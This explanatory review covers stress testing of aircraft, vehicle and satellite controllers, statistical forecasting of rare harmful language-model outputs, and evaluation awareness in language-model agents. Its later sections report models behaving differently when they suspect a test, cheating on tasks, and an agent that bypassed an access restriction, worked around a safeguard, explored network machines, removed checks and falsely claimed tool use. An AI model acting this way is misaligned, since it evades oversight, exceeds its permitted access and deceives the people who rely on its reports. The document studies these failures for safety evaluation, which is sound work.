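Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and could not read its internal state, so they controlled the random numbers that drove the simulation. They could then return to any earlier moment by replaying the same numbers.

A search of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations of each, found near collisions in 18 of the encounters. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to their first instruction. An instruction to climb could then send the lower aircraft towards the one above it. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

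The search might have missed failures in the other 82 encounters. Many of the failures it found were implausible, such as a pilot suddenly diving towards a passing aircraft. The simulator omitted the early traffic warnings that make such mistakes less likely.

The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of those 25, all three aircraft received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, so finding it was evidence that the method worked.

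Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed but the system it was replacing did not. They found such cases in 10 encounters, and cases where only the older system failed in 22. The same kind of comparison would be useful after engineers retrain a neural network, because it searches directly for situations that the new version handles worse than the old one.

Later studies extended the method to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, and found failures that were more likely to occur while using less computing. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network that steered a taxiing aircraft by camera.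 Their search found failures that needed less unusual image disturbances than those found by other methods.

But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search tends to find accidents no controller could have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the scoring, the search found a wider range of failures.

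*Dynasto* (2026) trains a program to provoke collisions with a self-driving car, then varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds in the collisions it finds. This exposes failures the first search missed. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned substitute for the simulator to choose which tests are worth running in full, and counts the distinct kinds of failure they reveal. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships, with disturbances that include weather and sensor noise.

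For the satellite, Hobbs and colleagues say they ran adaptive stress testing on the simple simulation, but they don't report what it found. They cite a separate paper on the subject. The tests could not have revealed a fault in the wheels or the control board unless the simulation included such faults.

### A warning 350 seconds in advance

The team also built BetterNet, a monitor that predicts whether the network is about to perform badly. They ran the network in the detailed simulation and recorded the values of its internal units and whether it met both pointing requirements. They fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of success from those values. A separate outlier score shows whether a situation differs from the ones used to fit the model.

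The team evaluated the watchdog on data from the flight. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, and the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from the target at about 1,250 seconds. That warning would give an operator or backup system almost six minutes to respond.

But the network missed the target because it was turning the sensor away from the Sun, as it was supposed to. The watchdog predicted a conflict between pointing at the target and avoiding the Sun, not a mistake by the network. A simple calculation from the directions of the target and the Sun might have given a similar warning. Hobbs and colleagues do not compare the two methods or report how often the watchdog gives false alarms.

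The outlier score stayed low throughout, so the flight was similar to the simulations used to fit the watchdog. That is encouraging for ordinary flights, but it doesn't show how the watchdog would behave if a wheel stopped responding to commands. The team could test this by simulating such a fault, leaving it out of the data used to fit the watchdog, and checking whether the outlier score rises.

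### Limiting what the network can do

A watchdog only warns, so the team's framework also includes runtime assurance to block or change unsafe commands. A switching system hands control to a simpler controller or puts the satellite in a safe mode. A filtering system changes the command only as much as needed to make it safe. If the network output a waypoint 40 degrees from the Sun, a filter could move it to 45 degrees.

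Checking only the waypoints is not enough, because the shortest turn between two safe waypoints on opposite sides of the Sun can sweep the sensor across it. A better check would predict the whole turn before allowing it. Hobbs and colleagues note that waypoint-level protection also has limited control over rotation speed and wheel force, and tends to intervene more often than necessary.

InnoCube had a simpler system called the Safety Cage, which limited the speed and acceleration of the wheels and switched off the network if the satellite rotated faster than 20 degrees a second on any axis. The satellite could then drift safely, because the solar panels on all its long sides generated enough power even while it tumbled. A lander has no equivalent safe state during descent.

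The engineers tightened these limits shortly after the satellite's deployment, but they had trained the network without the new ones. Djebko and colleagues first flew that version with its commands capped at the new limits, and it worked. They then retrained it with the limits included, because the original version might have turned the satellite too fast and triggered a shutdown.

Runtime assurance can catch mistakes that testing missed, unless the fault that caused them also affects the safety filter. If a faulty sensor gives the wrong direction for the Sun, the network may choose a dangerous waypoint and the filter may let it through. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of their filter to a later paper. Without those results, it is unclear whether the filter intervened during the flight and how much of the successful Sun avoidance was due to the network.

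### Did the ground tests predict the flight?

The team compared the flight with the simple simulation, the processor rig and the hardware rig. In all of them, the satellite followed the target while the Sun was far enough away, then turned aside as the Sun approached. The difference in orientation was usually less than 5 degrees and was largest while the satellite was settling after a big turn.

However, the team made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so they were not predictions. They are still a fair check of the simulator's physics, because a small error in those conditions could make a good model look inaccurate. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the starting conditions precisely days or weeks ahead, and that preflight tests mainly show trends and expected limits, but they do not publish any limits they set beforehand.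 A stronger test would be to simulate the flight from a wide range of possible starting conditions, record the range of results before launch, and check whether the flight stayed within it.

The three ground tests also provide less independent support than they seem to, because a computer calculated the satellite's motion in each of them. A 5-degree difference could violate the safety requirement when the sensor is 47 degrees from the Sun, though it matters little at 80 degrees.

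How closely a simulation seems to match reality also depends on which metric engineers choose. On InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues repeated the same turn six times in one session and simulated it for comparison. Once the satellite had settled, its average error on each axis was below 0.2 degrees both in orbit and in simulation. But it took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit and less than 40 seconds in every simulated run, judging by how long the simulated satellite then held its position. The team based its assessment on the settled periods because the turns were harder to observe and repeat. That is reasonable for judging pointing accuracy, but for a mission that has to turn quickly, the simulation would badly underestimate the time needed.

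InnoCube had no star camera, so the accuracy figures rely on orientation measurements from the same gyroscopes that guided the network. If the gyroscopes drifted, the satellite could turn away from its target without any error appearing in the data.

Agreement during normal operation is weak evidence of agreement in rare conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about extremes, and advises checking the extremes before making a safety claim. Engineers can do this by deliberately causing faults during a test, a method called fault injection. Hobbs and colleagues described it as a possible addition to their hardware tests but had not yet tried it.

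InnoCube's wheel problems suggest faults to start with, such as a wheel that starts 20 seconds late or reports the wrong speed. Engineers can also include faults in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control*, El Hariry, Cini and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn a simulated satellite after one of its three wheels had failed at random.

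The flight therefore supports a narrower claim than the team's. The ground tests reproduced the satellite's behaviour well when the starting conditions were accurate and the hardware worked, but they did not establish how often the network would fail or what it would do after a fault.

For now, engineers can test the exact network they will fly. Hobbs and colleagues expect later systems to receive regular updates from the ground, and some may eventually learn in orbit. Learning in orbit would leave little chance to test each new version, so safety would depend heavily on the watchdog and the runtime assurance. Engineers would need to test both against faults before launch.

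## Forecasting rare failures of language models from small tests

The satellite team ran only eight tests with real hardware. Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, and their developers can run thousands of tests cheaply. But users send these models billions of prompts a day, and nobody can check every answer before the user sees it. A failure that never occurs in testing may therefore happen every day after release.

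Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. If users then send 10 million prompts a day, the model will give about ten harmful answers a day. By the rule of three, the clean test rules out only failure rates above 0.3%, or 30,000 harmful answers a day. To rule out rates above one in a million, developers would need to test about 3 million prompts without getting a harmful answer.

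*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure probability by the number of prompts, but calls the result a first-order approximation because it does not account for users who adapt or attack the model.

### A probability for every prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to learn more from a test in which nothing goes wrong. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt with a probability of one in a thousand is much more worrying than a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion, but a single answer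 to either would almost certainly look safe.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading it can be to judge a model by one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

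Another language model judged the answers, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could affect the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged answers from another model, Olmo-3-7B, on only 18% of requests, so it probably flagged fewer than one safe answer in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word. This takes a single calculation per prompt and can detect a probability of one in a billion without a billion samples. But it misses every other way of wording the same information. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones can catch those other wordings, but 100 samples can't reliably distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from zero.

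### Extending a line beyond the tests

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the share of values above a high level shrinks by the same factor each time that level rises by a fixed amount.

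They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.93 for one in a thousand, and 0.37 for one in two. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the method assumes that, for the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts in use, the highest score should be close to the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast:

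ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the sign of b reversed.) The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose developers test 1,000 prompts and see no harmful answers. On the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in a million. The line then has slope a = −5.68 and intercept b = −21.8.

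| Number of prompts | Highest score on the line | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.03 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent in the worst prompt's odds of producing a harmful answer shrinks by a third, so odds of one in 10^9 become one in 10^6, then one in 10^4. Among a million prompts, the worst one should do so about once in 60 attempts. If users send each of the million prompts once, the line implies about a 12% chance of at least one harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

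Small changes in the line greatly change a forecast extrapolated this far. If the line had put the worst of 1,000 prompts at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast for the worst of a million prompts would be one in seven.

### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. Their misuse experiments covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the simulated deployment, then compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base versions of both models,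 which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The researchers compared the Gumbel method with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores and calculates the highest score to expect from it. The log-normal method relies mostly on ordinary prompts, whereas the Gumbel method uses only the ten most dangerous.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

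| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. That figure applies to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Across all the misuse settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A forecast that is too low can lead developers to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

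The last row of the table comes from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying the model's own data elsewhere. Jones and colleagues used about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, which gives the model the developer's standing instructions. One question asked whether the model would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones, and creating new ones counted as power-seeking. The errors were small partly because the probabilities were much less extreme than the probability of a specific harmful sentence. When no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the Gumbel method's error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

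In a smaller but more realistic misuse experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the worst prompt's rate of harmful answers stayed below 50% in the test but exceeded 50% in the deployment set, the forecast gave warning three times out of four.

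These experiments support using the method to decide where to test further, but not treating a forecast for a billion prompts as a measured failure rate. The largest simulated deployments for the worst-prompt forecasts had 90,000 prompts, and the aggregate-risk tests reached 500,000 only by reusing prompts from the set of 100,000.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

These misuse experiments drew their tests and simulated deployments from the same pool of generated prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in a dataset of real messages to ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

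In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). An offensive first word is only a rough sign of a harmful answer, but the experiment is still a useful warning because the prompts were real.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors to several causes. With only ten points, chance affects the slope of the line, which makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The true tail may also curve away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when the test set contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of prompt.

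Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in the invented example uses an obscure trick that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contains none, the line describes only the other prompts and gives a 12% chance of any harmful answer among a million. In use, about 100 of the million prompts would contain the trick, and about 50 would produce harmful answers. Fitting a different curve to the same scores would not help, because they contain no information about the trick.

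Developers also cannot correct the forecast by always adding the same safety margin. Using one harmful-word score for the model Qwen3-0.6B, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000, although in both cases the deployment set was ten times larger than the test set.

In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. He argues that examining a model's internal workings is more promising for such cases than observing only its outputs. Experiments have not yet shown this advantage. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) found that searching for inputs that cause a rare output gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values. Both methods beat random sampling,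 but the models were very small.

### Users adapt and developers change the model

Even a representative test set stops representing real use if users adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who did not adapt. In the invented example, a user who found the worst of the million prompts and sent it 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Other users could then copy the prompt.

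Rewording a request can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each; the rewrites were not designed to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

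They then used some of the rewritten requests to forecast the risk of the others, with good results. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. The second group was also only a little over twice the size of the first. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the forecasts would hold for new kinds of request or much larger deployments.

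A forecast also applies to only one version of a model. When Schwarzer and Niekum used ordinary safety training to stop a model from revealing a password, the model's highest chance of revealing it in their tests fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. After a change like that, developers need to score the prompts again and fit a new line. This takes little compute if each score requires a single calculation.

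They also need new prompts, because training the model to refuse the ten riskiest test prompts would lower the line even if similar prompts remained dangerous in deployment.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. This would help with gradual changes in how people use the model, but it might come too late to prevent a failure that does serious harm the first time it happens.

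### Making rare failures easier to count

Several newer methods try to measure the probability that a model will give any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 this way from 500 samples.

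The method requires access to the model's internal values, and it works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the altered model rarely produces one of the original's failures, most estimates will miss that failure, while a few will be far too high because one sample receives a huge weight.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers with the original model rather than an altered one, and periodically shift effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead makes failures more common and extrapolates back to the original rate. The researchers checked their estimates against direct counts, including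 a count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. Their published error bands leave out any curvature in the trend, so this method shares some of the uncertainty of the Gumbel line.

Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even during a test. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

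In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. The first attempts with real toxic prompts were less successful because the training left the models unable to answer ordinary prompts properly. A gentler version avoided this problem and reduced the squared error about threefold. Such training requires a large set of scored prompts, including examples of the rare dangerous kinds, and developers would have to repeat their other tests afterwards.

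### Agents that act over many steps

A language-model agent uses a model to choose a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. If an agent takes 200 actions in a task and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 2% of tasks will include a harmful action. In practice, the actions are not independent, because an early mistake can change the files and messages the agent sees later. Several actions that each look harmless can also cause harm together.

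Jones and colleagues' method could treat each whole task as one prompt and forecast the riskiest task. But developers cannot find the chance that a long task will end in harm with a single calculation, so they would have to estimate it by running the task many times. Testing 1,000 one-hour tasks 100 times each would take 100,000 hours of running time, though parallel copies would shorten the wait. Even then, most tasks with a one in 1,000 chance of harm would show no failures in their 100 runs.

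Importance sampling also becomes harder over many steps, because the correction multiplies the probability ratios from every step. If an altered agent is twice as likely as the original to choose each of 20 successive actions, the whole sequence counts for only about a millionth of a run. Small differences between ratios compound, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues leave agents and long conversations to future work, though they outline a version for conversations that would use a simulated user.

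Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel method on a simple agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. They forecast its worst performance on 1,920 layouts from its results on 96. Only about 0.15% of layouts had many traps, so the smaller set usually contained none of them. Training the agent to be predictable reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and improved the agent's worst performance.

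This shows that the method can work for a sequence of actions when testers can score each attempt precisely. The grid was small enough that testers could calculate exactly how much worse the agent's route was than the best possible one. Testers have no such exact score for an agent that works for hours on a computer network, and they may not know every action that could cause harm.

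## Language-model agents that may recognise a test

A developer can ask a language-model agent to repair a program or work on a mathematical problem, then leave it running for hours. The agent chooses its own steps, and usually nobody reads its commands as it issues them, so it may go wrong long before anyone checks.

The probe's software will behave on a test rig as it would in space if engineers feed it realistic sensor readings at realistic times. A language model's training text, however, includes exam questions, software tests and research on AI safety, so the model may detect that a task looks invented and respond differently. Identifying a task as a test, correctly or not, is called evaluation awareness.

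Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 2% of tasks when it takes them for tests, and in 12% of tasks otherwise. If it takes 80% of the developers' test tasks for tests, they will measure a failure rate of

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

In real use, it might suspect a test in only 5% of tasks. Its failure rate would then be

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 12% = 11.5%.

Running more of the same tests would only measure the 4% more precisely. Test awareness also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If an agent never oversteps when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90% of runs, only about 30 of 299 clean runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit on its failure rate under those conditions is about 10%, not 1%.

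### Measuring recognition

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers used these scores to calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

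The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of every transcript, but AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the transcripts, so an equal rise in suspicion across all of them doesn't change it.

The choice of transcripts can still distort the result. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use than those written by other companies' models. A collection with many real Claude conversations would therefore make any model look better at recognising tests. The best questions also differed between models, and using a fixed set lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08.

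Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not check.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and count how often it mentions a test. This misses any recognition that the model does not put into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for such recognition in the internal values of six open models. It used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. It then averaged the differences in the model's internal values between the two prompts. In every model, the resulting pattern separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an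 AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of honesty tests contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal pattern barely predicted which answers contained one. Strengthening the pattern made some of the models mention tests more often, so it probably has some influence. But benchmark questions differ in style from users' messages, and the pattern may partly reflect that difference.

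### A rise during training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also found that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. To find where the reasoning came from, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a part of o3's training that rewarded it for solving problems and came before any safety training. During this part, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

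In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. But a broader habit, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, increased in both kinds of test. A metagaming model reasons about how someone might score or monitor its work, even though the task mentions neither. On an impossible programming task, for example, it might consider whether hidden tests would expose a false claim of success. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, so metagaming can also affect real use. An agent that behaves well only because it expects monitoring may behave badly when it thinks it is unmonitored.

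Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. On the impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs between the end of the problem-solving training and release. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Despite these larger drops, Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about scoring.

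A test can become unusable when a model is highly aware that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, a tester can run the same task with and without a clear sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on two of Anthropic's models. The task offered an opportunity to cheat, and one version of it included an added sentence saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

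| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model therefore cheated less in both conditions, but its advantage was much larger when it had been told about the benchmark. On a separate programming task that was not designed as a trap, it still exploited a weakness in the scoring. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one task. A model may also behave differently when it is told about a test than when it recognises one for itself.

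Anthropic's measurements show that awareness of being tested is becoming more common among its models. In automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal values, and another model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether to adjust the measured failure rate up or down.

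Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

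The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. The purpose they inferred mattered more. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

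The study did not assign these guesses at random, so some scenarios may have made both the wrong guess and the wrong action more likely. The test cases and the real ones also matched only approximately. Still, the result is a good reason not to correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) similarly recommends reporting models' beliefs about what a test measures, because different beliefs have different effects. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, but it studied the change in behaviour in depth in only one model.

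### An agent that did not stop at a barrier

Tests can also miss a failure because they are too short or too simple, even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some employees access to it under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's earlier evaluations had not captured.

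Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction on their working environment, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post the results only to an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around the restriction on outside access, and published its work.

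The model took about an hour to find a way out. It would have passed a test that ended after 30 minutes, and an earlier model that gave up would have passed an hour-long test. Monitoring allowed OpenAI to close the public submission quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around it and said so in both its messages to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, because a series of acceptable actions could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

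Making the separate checks stricter would interrupt many harmless tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 87% of harmless tasks that take 200 actions. A more lenient monitor may miss a harmful plan spread across many steps. A monitor that reads the whole sequence can compare it with what the user asked for, so it can base a single decision on more information.

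### From incidents to new tests

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the failures to write new tests. It reports that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. One apparent cause of the failures was that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so the company trained this model to retain them.

As a form of runtime assurance, OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole task, pauses it if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and alerts the user. The user can then inspect the model's actions and let the task continue if it was a false alarm.

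Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

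This is useful evidence about the known failures, but it does not give a failure rate. OpenAI does not publish the number of replays or the share it caught, and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour. The company had also used such incidents to design the safeguards, so they were no more a fresh sample than the forty moon arrivals that an engineer reruns after a repair.

Like the Earth Observing-1 team, OpenAI extended authority in steps. It restored only limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Without knowing the number and length of the tasks, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the risk from that report.

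OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before a later model, GPT-6 Astra, could be used internally, and it monitored every task in full, including the model's reasoning. By then, a team could catch some failures before its colleagues started using the model, rather than relying on them to find those failures.

Tests based on incidents cover only failures that have already happened. In December 2026, OpenAI described another approach, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures in other models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and do not show how often a problem occurs in real work, a limitation shared with adaptive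 stress testing.

### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a failure will occur, developers need test cases that resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took theirs from conversations that users had already had with ChatGPT. They worked as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
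2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and to count known ones.
5. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations and compare.

Suppose a user asks a travel question, gets an answer from the old model, and then asks for the latest train times. The new model receives this conversation and writes only the answer about the trains. If it falsely claims to have looked up the times, the grader counts one case of deception.

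The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which it selects because they caused trouble before, were correct in 7 of 13.

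The replay forecasts did less well against the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay gave a better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not a better average score. Many rates had hardly changed, so assuming no change was hard to beat. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay had the smaller error for eight. This comparison matters more for a release decision, because a developer mainly needs warning of large changes.

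The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

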